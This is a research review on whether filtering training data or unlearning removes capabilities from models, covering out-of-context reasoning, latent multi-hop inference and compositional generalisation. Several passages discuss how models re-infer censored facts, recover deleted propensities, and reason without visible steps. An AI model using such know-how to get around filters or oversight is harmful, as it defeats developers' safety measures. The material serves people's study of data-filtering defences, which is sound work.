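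Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, repeated the test with the amount of language a young child hears. They trained models on 10, 30 or 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, and tested four rules that linguists have long thought too rare in children's input to learn from examples. One rule is that turning "the man who did read the book will leave" into a question moves "will", not "did". Sentences that show which word to move made up about 0.2% of the data. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, still scored above chance on all four rules when trained without any direct evidence for them.

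| Words of training text | Direct evidence removed | Direct evidence kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 63.6% | 60.3% |
| 30 million | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| 50 million | 69.0% | 66.9% |

The models without direct evidence even did slightly better on average, although the differences between rules and between training runs are large. This agrees with Patil and colleagues' result but is a weak test of deletion. On the question rule, models scored between 53% and 56% whether or not they had seen the deciding sentences. They had learned almost nothing from those sentences, so deleting them could remove almost nothing. Kandpal and colleagues also found that models learned almost nothing about facts that only a few documents mention.

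Studies differ on whether indirect evidence is enough. According to Dai and colleagues, *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) found only weak generalisation from it.

### Deleting the relatives and keeping the examples

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which related data might matter, whereas Dai and colleagues used influence functions to select it. They scored every sentence by how much it helped a model prefer the grammatical sentence in a set of test pairs. They then selected the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that contained no direct evidence, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained without these sentences but with all the direct evidence, and tested on pairs they had not used for the scoring. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies.

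Removing the related sentences did more damage than removing random sentences for all 15 rules, in each of five models with different starting weights. The extra damage ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test usually did no more damage than removing random ones.

Five rules had enough direct evidence for Dai and colleagues to remove 60,000 randomly chosen sentences of that too.

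| Rule | Random sentences removed | Direct evidence removed | Share of all direct evidence | Relatives removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees across "that aren't disturbing Natalie" | 76.5% | 69.1% | 87% | 64.2% |
| Verb agrees across "of lights" | 90.1% | 90.0% | 13% | 80.4% |
| Verb agrees with a nearby subject | 93.1% | 92.3% | 21% | 89.9% |
| Which verbs can be passive | 86.6% | 84.0% | 57% | 80.8% |
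| Where "at least" and "at most" can go | 72.5% | 71.3% | 34% | 40.1% |

The table shows that a model can depend heavily on sentences that don't contain the construction, even when plenty of direct examples are available. It doesn't show that relatives matter more than direct examples, because Dai and colleagues took the most influential relatives out of more than two million sentences but picked the direct examples at random.

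The agreement rules in the top two rows are the clearest cases. Their filters count every sentence with the relevant structure as direct evidence, regardless of its words, so apart from parsing errors, none of the related sentences that were deleted contained that structure. Deleting them still lowered scores by about 12 and 10 points. For some other rules, the deleted sentences probably included examples the filters missed, such as "those products", and Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many.

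The largest drops are harder to interpret. In the last row, accuracy fell to 40%. For another rule it fell from 51% to 6%, so the model nearly always rated the wrong sentence higher. A model that had only lost the rule would more likely score near 50%, the level of chance. Dai and colleagues had removed sentences that push the model towards the right answer and kept those that push it towards the wrong one. When a model has learned a rule only weakly, a small push is enough to reverse many of its answers. Filtering out a whole subject would remove both kinds of sentence, so it might not have this effect.

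### A preference that comes from the whole language

English speakers say "she gave it to the boy who signed up for the class" more readily than "she gave the boy who signed up for the class it", because they like to put the shorter item first. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) examines where language models get this preference. The researchers trained models with about 125 million parameters on 88 million words of BabyLM text, and measured how strongly the difference in length between the two items predicted the model's preferred order. A negative coefficient means the model puts short items first.

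| Training data | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.174 |
| Each "give" sentence in both orders | −0.081 |
| Every "give" sentence in the opposite order | −0.012 |
| No "give" sentences | −0.048 |
| No "give" sentences or others with two items after the verb | −0.056 |
| The same, with all other sentences reordered short-first | −0.064 |
| The same, reordered at random | −0.017 |
| The same, reordered long-first | 0.010 |
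| The same, long-first with the main word last | 0.055 |

("Give" sentences here means any with this choice of order, whatever the verb.)

Deleting the direct examples weakened the preference for putting short items first but did not remove it. Deleting their closest relatives, such as "Jack sprayed the paint on the wall", made no further difference. The preference disappeared only when Yao and colleagues changed the word order of the remaining sentences, and it reversed when they put long items first and the main word of each phrase last. The long-first models showed less of the preference than models trained on randomly ordered text, even though they were better at predicting text in their own word order. This suggests that the change was not just a result of unnatural word order making models worse at everything.

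So the model had learned to put short items first from English as a whole, and there was no particular set of documents whose deletion would remove the preference. Reversing the "give" sentences nearly cancelled it, whereas removing them left over a quarter of it. Opposing examples also worked better than deletion in Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

Undetected examples could explain a little of what remained. Yao and colleagues checked 4,000 supposedly clean sentences by hand, found one such example, and estimated that about 2,250 were left in the corpus. They added the same number of reversed sentences to cancel them out. Because the estimate rests on a single example, the true number could be several times higher.

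### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can often learn a task from solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Ordinary text rarely contains lists of solved examples, so it isn't obvious which documents teach this skill. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suspected that the skill comes from pairs of phrases in the same text that follow a similar pattern. For example, a report on infant mortality might mention rates "in 2013" and later "in 2015", and the earlier phrase helps to predict the later one.

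To find such pairs, they trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on earlier phrases and checked whether it then predicted the last word of a later phrase better:

strength = log p(last word, after the step) − log p(last word, before the step)

"Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning" examines which training text helps a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. The researchers looked for pairs of phrases in the same passage where training on the earlier phrase made the later one easier to predict. In the pairs where this effect was strongest, they replaced the last word of the later phrase with a random one. They then continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text and tested them on nine simple tasks, such as changing "fly" to "flew", with 64 to 128 solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy above chance fell by 51% on average, compared with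 1.5% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen words.

The models trained on the altered text could still learn the tasks through fine-tuning. With 128 examples of each task, they did about as well as models trained on text with random replacements. The alteration had therefore impaired their ability to pick up a task from the prompt, not their ability to perform it.

Repeated phrases are the most obvious kind of parallel structure, and earlier studies had linked them to this skill. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues left repetitions intact and altered only the other parallel pairs, accuracy still fell by 38%, and by 82% on a task that only required copying the input. The models had evidently been learning to copy partly from pairs that weren't repetitions.

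Larger models kept more of the skill. R was 0.29 for the smallest model, with 117 million parameters, 0.48 for the next, and about 0.62 for the two largest. Part of this difference could come from the training settings, since the two largest models learned at a third of the speed. But R also differed between the two smallest, which shared a setting.

This experiment differs from pure deletion in two ways. The models had already learned from the original text, which should make the skill harder to remove. But training on the random words also discouraged them from using earlier patterns in a text to predict what comes next, which is more like Yao and colleagues' reversed sentences than their deleted ones. Training from scratch without the parallel structures could therefore remove either more than half of the skill or less than half.

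### Removing close matches, then a whole style

Two experiments on images come closest to directly comparing a narrow deletion with a wide one. Both used CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can classify a picture by choosing the best-fitting description. CLIP recognises drawings far better than older models trained mostly on photographs. This might be because it learned what things look like in general, or just because its training data included many drawings.

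In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues added ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million mostly photographic images, to about 200 million captioned images. For each test picture, they deleted every training image that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet image did. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the rest.

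| Images deleted | Number | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy on art and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Close matches to the test sketches | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Close matches to the test renditions | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Close matches to any of six tests | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Chance accuracy is close to zero with so many categories, so R is about 0.89 for sketches when their close matches are gone. An ImageNet-trained model that did equally well on photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore concluded that close matches were not the main reason for CLIP's success. But they noted that for a test sketch of a dog, they had deleted similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats, so CLIP might have recognized the dog by combining those with photographs of dogs.

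A follow-up by a partly different team, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), closed this gap. The team labelled thousands of images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They estimated that at least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 deletion were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% of the original 200 million. By that count, the deletion had missed about three quarters of the renditions.

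They then built a training set of 57 million natural images, accepting an image only when the classifier was confident enough to be right 98% of the time. CLIP trained on this set did noticeably worse on renditions. They concluded that much of the original CLIP's performance on renditions came from training on images in the same style, although they found some generalisation from one style to the other. The new set is also much smaller than the original, so a fair comparison needs a mixed set of the same size.

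The 2023 experiment deleted too little to test whether CLIP could recognise sketches without training on them. It removed near-copies of the test pictures but left other pictures in the same style. Taken alone, its result would have suggested that CLIP didn't need to train on sketches to recognise them. A developer could make the same mistake by deleting only the documents closest to a set of test questions and concluding that the model's ability comes from unrelated data.

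### Accuracy and the number of examples

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) looked at models like CLIP without deleting anything, by counting how often each concept appears in the training data. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

Every tenfold increase in examples adds b percentage points of accuracy. If deletion worked the same way in reverse, removing 90% of a concept's examples would lower accuracy by b points, and removing 99% would lower it by 2b. The last few examples removed would then matter as much as the many removed before them, which agrees with Rathi and Radford's finding that a filter's first few errors do the most damage. The formula cannot describe complete deletion, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but concepts with no examples had the lowest average accuracy.

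A correlation like this can overstate the effect of deletion. In the 2023 experiment, CLIP recognised 35% of the test sketches that had nothing similar in its training data and up to 69% of those that had near-duplicates. But deleting the close matches lowered its accuracy by only about five points, partly because moderately similar images took their place.

The formula also counts all examples of a concept equally, whichever ones are removed. A drawing of a dog counts the same as a photograph of one, even though it helps more when the model has to recognise drawings. The close matches to the sketches made up about 4% of the training images. If they had been spread evenly over all concepts, the formula would predict a loss of 0.018b from removing them, or about a fifth of a point if b were 10, a value chosen only for illustration. The actual loss on sketches was 5.4 points.

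### How the loss grows as the deletion widens

Some results can be expressed as a retained fraction, R. For the preference, R is the coefficient after deletion divided by the coefficient before.

| Capability | What the experimenters removed or altered | R |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising sketches | Close matches to the test | 0.89 |
| "A beautiful five days" | Every direct example | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Preferring short items first | Every direct example | 0.28 |
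| Preferring short items first | Direct examples and close relatives | 0.32 |
| Preferring short items first | The same, with all other word order randomised | 0.10 |
| Learning from prompt examples | The strongest parallel structures | 0.29 to 0.63 |

Only rows about the same capability are comparable. The choice of measure alone can double R. Yao and colleagues also report a correlation between length and preferred order, which weakened from −0.43 to −0.24 when they deleted the direct examples. R is 0.56 when calculated from this correlation and 0.28 when calculated from the coefficients, because a preference can become much weaker and still be fairly consistent.

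Near-copies of the test material account for little of the score, and removing a whole kind of data does far more damage. Between these extremes, the loss does not grow steadily. Once the direct examples were gone, deleting their relatives too clearly hurt the rare construction but not the preference for short items. Dai and colleagues varied the size of the deletion for two rules. When they removed 60,000 relatives instead of 20,000, the extra loss rose from 5.4 to 8.6 points for one rule and from 1.9 to 3.2 for the other. Deleting three times as much therefore raised the extra loss about 1.6 times, which would be expected if the ranking had put the most useful sentences first.

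Resemblance is a poor guide to which related data matters. Deleting phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" had almost no effect, even though that phrase looks more like "a beautiful five days" than "a few plums" does. To find the related data that did matter, researchers needed either a linguist's hypothesis or a ranking by influence, and then had to retrain models to check it. Dai and colleagues' 275 training runs used about 5,700 hours on data-centre graphics chips, even though their models had only 67 million parameters.

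## Inferring deleted facts from the evidence that remains

The grammar experiments show that a model can learn a rule from sentences that never display it, and a model can recover a deleted fact in a similar way. After the statements and hints about the Orrel Bridge are deleted, no document names Ines Mavrin as its designer, but the council minute and the list of prizewinners together still imply that Mavrin designed it. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model draws a conclusion like this from facts spread over its training data, with none of them in the prompt.

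Each training step only adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the text better. A fact that no document states can still help to predict many documents at once, so training can push the weights towards encoding it without any explicit instruction to draw conclusions.

### How distances give away a city

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between known cities and a city identified only by a number, such as "City 50337". No training document revealed which city it was. They then asked the model to name it.

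In principle, three distances are enough to locate a city. Suppose the documents put the city 5,800 km from New York, 6,500 km from Nairobi and 9,700 km from Tokyo. The first distance places it somewhere on a circle around New York. A circle around Nairobi crosses the first one at two points, one close to Paris and the other in the Atlantic, about 300 km off Senegal. The Atlantic point is about 13,800 km from Tokyo, so the third distance leaves only Paris.

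In the real training data, Treutlein and colleagues added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest 100 km. Distances of 5,700, 6,700 and 9,600 km would then fit London as well as Paris. But they compared each hidden city with 500 known ones, and the errors largely cancel over that many distances. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't identify the hidden city from a close neighbour.

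The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked which of five dishes people commonly eat in City 50337, with the four wrong dishes drawn from nearby countries, the models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

The model already had a good idea of where Paris is. Once training ties the label to Paris, that knowledge predicts all the distances, so the model doesn't have to memorise each one separately. Treutlein and colleagues think the link forms during fine-tuning, not when the model answers. When they instead put up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it write out any reasoning, it failed to work out the city. A model that can't do this from documents in its prompt is unlikely to do it from memorised ones.

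### Coins, functions and parities

Treutlein and colleagues ran four more tasks of this kind. The results below are for GPT-3.5.

| Task | Each training document gives | The model must infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction | Which city the number stands for | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Above baseline, but low |
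| Functions | Outputs of named functions | What each function computes | About 65% for x − 1, almost nothing for x + 5 |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Both functions | Above baseline, but poor |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

A model might answer "Paris" to any question about an unknown city because Paris is famous. For open-ended questions, the baseline was therefore how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different city or function. For most of the multiple-choice questions about cities, the baseline was the model's score before fine-tuning.

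The coin task shows how much evidence a model can pool. Some models were trained on coins that landed on one side 70% of the time, and others on coins that did so 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each document reported only one. When asked which figure was right, every model favoured 80%, but the models trained on the 80% coins favoured it more strongly. Treutlein and colleagues could use that difference to tell which coins a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases. GPT-3.5 could not reliably distinguish biased coins from fair ones.

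The failures are hard to predict. Nobody knows why the models could define x − 1 but not x + 5, especially since they could define x + 883 in a separate run. They were also weak at combining the functions they had inferred. When they had to apply one function to the output of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 points, even after being trained on such combinations with other functions.

Treutlein and colleagues also gave four tasks to GPT-4, a stronger model, leaving out the function task because of its cost. GPT-4 did better on all four. They suggest that the ability may improve with scale, but they could not see how the two models differed in design or training.

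### Why a filtered corpus is a harder case

Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could piece together a dangerous fact after someone had censored every statement of it. Their experiments made the inference easier than it would be in a filtered corpus.

The hints were concentrated. Each hidden city had about 5,000 training examples, and the models trained on nothing else. Instructions at the top of every example explained that a company had given real cities code numbers. A filtered corpus might instead contain a few hints among billions of unrelated documents, with no shared label to connect them.

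The models had also already learned a great deal about Paris in pretraining, and only had to connect a new label to it. If a filter had removed everything about Paris from the pretraining data, the models might still have inferred the city's location from the distances, but they could not have inferred its name or its food.

When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to other places in Turkey. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this to a pretraining bias towards famous cities, and they chose well-known cities for the main experiment to avoid it. A deleted fact is more like Ankara than a well-known city, because deletion makes the right answer rarer in the training data than the wrong alternatives.

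Pretraining data are also far more varied than these fine-tuning sets, and Treutlein and colleagues think this variety could either help or hinder inference. Finding out would require pretraining one model on data without statements of a fact and another on data that also lacks the evidence implying it, then comparing the two. Nobody seems to have published such a test for facts.

The closest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model was trained on plenty of related biology, yet it scored at chance on the completion questions, so it can't have inferred many of the deleted facts in a form it could use on those questions. This is some reassurance about models of 6.9 billion parameters, but it is weaker evidence about larger models, or about facts that the remaining text implies more directly.

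### Chaining two facts without writing down the steps

Identifying Mavrin requires only combining two facts in the right order, not averaging over hundreds of documents. A model that writes out its reasoning can often do this, but one that has to answer immediately must do both steps inside the network.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues studied how that ability develops. They trained small transformers from scratch on about 40,000 invented facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The training data also included many two-step conclusions, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", drawn from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

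Wang, Yue and colleagues trained a model that memorised its data after about 14,000 training steps. Up to then, it had never answered more than 9.2% of new two-step questions correctly. After roughly 50 times as many training steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly, a late jump that researchers call grokking. But it still scored zero after two million steps on two-step questions built from facts it had seen only individually.

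The order of the network's layers explains this result. The model looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so the second fact had to be stored in the upper layers too. Training stores a fact there only if it has served as the second step in some training example, and the isolated 5% never had. Long training is not always necessary, however. With 18 two-step conclusions per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished memorising the training data.

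Full-size models fail in much the same way. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and could say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps. Without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance, although their training had included 450 worked cases with other people.

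Llama 3 could sometimes connect the two facts when both appeared in the same training document, though in a filtered corpus such a document would count as leakage. It could also sometimes connect them when one fact was real and came from pretraining. After training on the statement that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, it could sometimes name that language's creator. Its accuracy with one real fact averaged about 20%. It recalled the real fact only about 65% of the time, so it made the connection in roughly three out of ten possible cases.

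Wang, Yue and colleagues' account would explain why real facts help. Many pretraining texts probably use the fact of who created Scala as the second step in a longer chain of reasoning, whereas no text uses Hay's birthplace this way. But Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still could not combine them. They suspect that a name the model has learned to produce as an answer may not work internally as a starting point for looking up another fact, but they leave open why a real fact makes such a difference.

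### Longer chains and stronger models

Longer chains of reasoning need many more training examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on facts about 500 invented people with 20 kinds of relationship. The model needed 20,000 examples to learn to answer two-step questions, ten times as many for three-step questions, and a hundred times as many for four-step questions.

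Longer chains needed more training examples because they allow more possible combinations of relationships. With 20 relationships, there are 400 two-step routes from each person and 160,000 four-step ones. When Yao, Du and colleagues allowed only one relationship in each of the first two steps, the model learned four-step questions from the original 20,000 examples. Teaching short chains before long ones also reduced the number of examples needed, but that number still grew with the length of the chain.

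These figures count practice questions, not documents about a particular fact. A large model gets its practice from all of its pretraining data, and a filter that removes one subject leaves nearly all of that data in place.

Recent models have become much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately.

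| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini depend partly on Greenblatt adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the model more computation before its answer but no useful text. Without the added numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini has no setting that turns off its written reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but he sees a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated the scores.

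This means a model is more likely to infer a deleted fact by combining two remaining documents than the experiments on invented facts suggest, at least where the remaining facts are well known. Opus 4 did much better, at 52%, on two-step questions about facts that Greenblatt thought were more prominent, though Gemini did slightly worse on them. A fact from an obscure council minute is more like the invented facts that Balesni and colleagues used.

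All these tests also make the inference easier by stating its steps in the question. "Who created Kevin's favourite programming language?" names both steps. "Who designed the Orrel Bridge?" doesn't mention the Tarn Prize, so the model would have to work out that the prize is relevant before using it to find the answer.

### Inferring a name or a trait from examples

Models can sometimes infer the likely cause of an observation, which philosophers call abduction. A person does this when they see a wet lawn and conclude that it rained. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies.

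The researchers then put such replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. However, it also did so 49% of the time without any example replies, which weakens the result. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

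In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o over seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model already trained on descriptions of this behaviour used as many such words after four rounds as a model without that training did after seven. Descriptions of a behaviour can therefore make it easier to teach. If a developer deletes every demonstration of a propensity but keeps texts that describe it, the propensity could return quickly in a relearning test even though no demonstration had left a trace in the weights.

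Models can also infer a general trait from examples. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several studies by Betley and colleagues. In one, models fine-tuned on insecure program code could describe their own code as insecure. In another, a model trained to give 19th-century bird names also behaved in other contexts as if it lived in that century. A filter that looks for statements of the trait would find none in such data.

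### Facts that other facts imply

The same problem arises in unlearning, when a developer wants to remove a single fact from a trained model. Suppose the model has learned that Ada's mother is Beth and that Beth's husband is Carl. Removing the fact that Carl is Ada's father may achieve little, because anyone who gets the other two facts out of the model can easily guess it, though Carl could be a stepfather.

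Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define what a sufficient deletion would be. Let K be the set of facts the model knows and R a set of rules, such as "a mother's husband is the father". The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from it by applying the rules as often as necessary. Removing a set of facts U deeply unlearns a target fact k if

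k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Once U is deleted, the target fact k must no longer follow from what remains. The deletion is minimal if restoring any part of U would make k follow again.

Suppose the model knows five facts about this family:

- Ada's father is Carl.
- Carl's child is Ada.
- Ada's mother is Beth.
- Beth's husband is Carl.
- Carl's wife is Beth.

The developer must delete the first two facts because each reveals the answer. To block the remaining route, through Beth, the developer can delete the fact that Beth is Ada's mother, for a total of three deletions. Deleting the marriage instead brings the total to four, because the model knows it in both directions. Both sets of deletions are minimal, even though one is larger, because keeping any fact from either set would let the model recover the answer.

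Wu and colleagues score an unlearning method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removes, measured on the set it comes closest to removing in full. A method that removed only the first two facts would have a recall of two thirds, but Ada's father could still be deduced, so even a method with high recall can fail to protect the target fact. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows.

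Researchers fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 400 family relationships and 300 other facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They then tried to unlearn 55 facts, one at a time, some of which required removing more than ten others. None of the four unlearning methods averaged 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept, with any model. At best, a model kept 77% of its other facts when recall reached 0.8. Removing only the target fact did little damage to the others.

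The losses fell mainly on related knowledge. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the target. When it reached a recall of 0.8 on the two largest models, the models kept more than 80% of the facts about jobs and birthplaces but only about 60% of the family relationships. A developer using a filter would face a different problem, because removing ten supporting facts would require catching the documents that state each of them.

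These definitions assume strict rules, but in ordinary text a document can make a fact likely without implying it. For example, a page about Dante's exile from Florence makes it likely that he was born there. A developer may therefore have to remove much more evidence than any minimal set contains.

### Finding the cheapest facts to remove

Real models don't come with a list of facts and rules, so Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, searched for the connections inside two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They used facts from the Harry Potter novels, which were probably in both models' pretraining data. To find routes to a target, they repeatedly asked a model about related people and also decoded its internal activity for names missing from its answers. Another model then judged whether the facts on each route supported the target.

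The next step is to choose which facts to remove. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The model could infer this from their father, Arthur, or from their mother, Molly. Give each link a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, with these invented values:

| Parent | Link to Ron | Link to Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Molly | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The four links have a total confidence of 3.0, but breaking one link on each route is enough. Removing both of Ginny's links does this with the lowest total, 1.3. Finding that set is a standard problem in graph theory called minimum cut. Weighting the links by the model's confidence favours keeping facts with higher confidence.

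Wang, Niu and colleagues tried three ways of unlearning 100 facts from each model, using five unlearning methods for each way. The first score below measures how thoroughly they broke the routes to the target facts, where 1 means completely. The second is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answered the same way after unlearning. Both scores are averages over the five methods.

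| Facts unlearned | Qwen: routes broken | Qwen: neighbours unchanged | Gemma: routes broken | Gemma: neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

In Qwen, the minimum cut breaks most of the routes that the full deletion breaks and spares more of the neighbouring facts. In Gemma it breaks fewer routes, but the full deletion is hardly a usable alternative there. With two of the five methods, the full deletion removed the routes by destroying almost everything the model could do, changing every neighbouring answer and reducing the score on a reasoning test to zero.

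Unlearning only the targets broke a surprising number of routes in Qwen. Wang, Niu and colleagues chose the 100 facts with the most supporting routes as targets, so many of these facts probably involve the same central characters and support one another. Deleting only the target might break fewer routes if the target were isolated.

The routes-broken score is only an indirect measure of whether a model can still name the target. It counts a route as broken once the model gets any fact on it wrong in a multiple-choice test, and it ignores routes that the researchers never identified. To see how many routes their search missed, Wang, Niu and colleagues built a reference map from the novels. The map contained 3,197 valid routes for Qwen and 2,794 for Gemma, while the search inside the models found 2,618 and 1,376. The search missed about half of Gemma's routes, which may be one reason the minimum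 cut worked less well on that model. The minimum cut also worked less well with more targets. In Qwen, its average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

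## Rebuilding a deleted skill from other skills

A model can infer a deleted fact only if the remaining text implies it. A deleted skill may be easier to recover, because many skills combine parts that unrelated documents teach. Suppose a developer deletes every document that shows how to turn an American recipe for four people into a metric recipe for ten. Other pages still teach what a recipe looks like, how to multiply by 2.5 and how many grams are in an ounce. A model that has learned all this may be able to do the conversion without having seen an example.

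Researchers call this compositional generalisation, which means combining separately learned parts in new ways. To prevent it, the developer would have to delete one of the parts, but multiplication is useful for much more than recipes. Mathematical reasoning may pose the same problem, because influence scores suggest that it draws on documents that demonstrate a general method.

### How success depends on the parts

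Take a task with k parts, and suppose the model gets each part right with probability p. If one mistake spoils the result, and mistakes on different parts are independent, then

P(success) = p^k

For a task with five parts, this gives:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of success on the whole task | Approximate gain from one more percentage point on every part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.3 points |
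| 0.9 | 59.0% | 3.3 points |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 4.8 points |

When p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of success on the whole task rises by only 3 points. The next rise of the same size, from 0.5 to 0.9, adds 56 points. Someone who tested only the whole task would see almost no improvement for much of the training and then a sudden jump, although every part had been improving steadily.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, found that image generators can learn to produce combinations of concepts that were withheld from their training. They trained the models on artificial images that each combined a few simple concepts. For example, a model might train on large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. It has never seen a small blue triangle, but it has seen small shapes, blue shapes and triangles. The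 models first memorised the training images, then learned to produce unseen combinations similar to them, and only later less similar ones. Progress on each concept multiplied the effect of progress on the others, so the ability to produce unseen combinations appeared suddenly. Okawa and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly in larger models.

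A deletion experiment on a small model can mislead. If a task has five parts and the model gets each right half the time, it will fail the whole task 97% of the time, even if the documents that demonstrate the task were never deleted. A larger model trained on the same filtered data might get each part right 90% of the time and succeed in more than half its attempts.

The formula also shows that a filter's effect depends on what it removes. If p is 0.99 for each of five parts, the chance of success is 95%. Lowering p for one part to 0.5 reduces that chance to 48%, and lowering it to zero removes the skill completely. Deleting demonstrations of the whole task without affecting the parts changes none of these numbers.

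The independence assumption rarely holds exactly. If the same inputs are difficult for every part, mistakes occur together and the model succeeds more often than p^k, up to 90% of the time when p is 0.9. A model may also notice a mistake and try again. A second try at each failed part would raise p from 0.9 to 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, and the chance of success from 59% to 95%. Programming tasks often allow this because faulty code produces error messages.

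The formula also treats combining the parts as free. Let c be the probability that a model puts the parts together correctly when it gets all of them right. Then

P(success) = c · p^k

A model that had mastered every part would still fail if c were close to zero, as it often was in early experiments with neural networks.

### A known command in a new sentence

*Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a set of tests in which a network must translate written commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the standard networks for language before transformers.

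*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) summarises Lake and Baroni's results. When Lake and Baroni split the commands randomly between training and testing, the networks were almost perfect. The networks did very poorly when the test commands required longer action sequences than the training commands, or when a command appeared only on its own in training but in longer sentences in the test. For example, a network trained on "jump" only by itself, with the output JUMP, and on "walk", "run" and "look" in many kinds of sentences, could not interpret "jump twice" correctly.

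This is close to a deletion experiment. Removing every sentence that combined "jump" with something else removed the networks' ability to combine it, even though they still knew the word and had seen plenty of similar combinations. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) suggests that the networks had memorised real patterns in the training data, where "jump" never occurred with another word.

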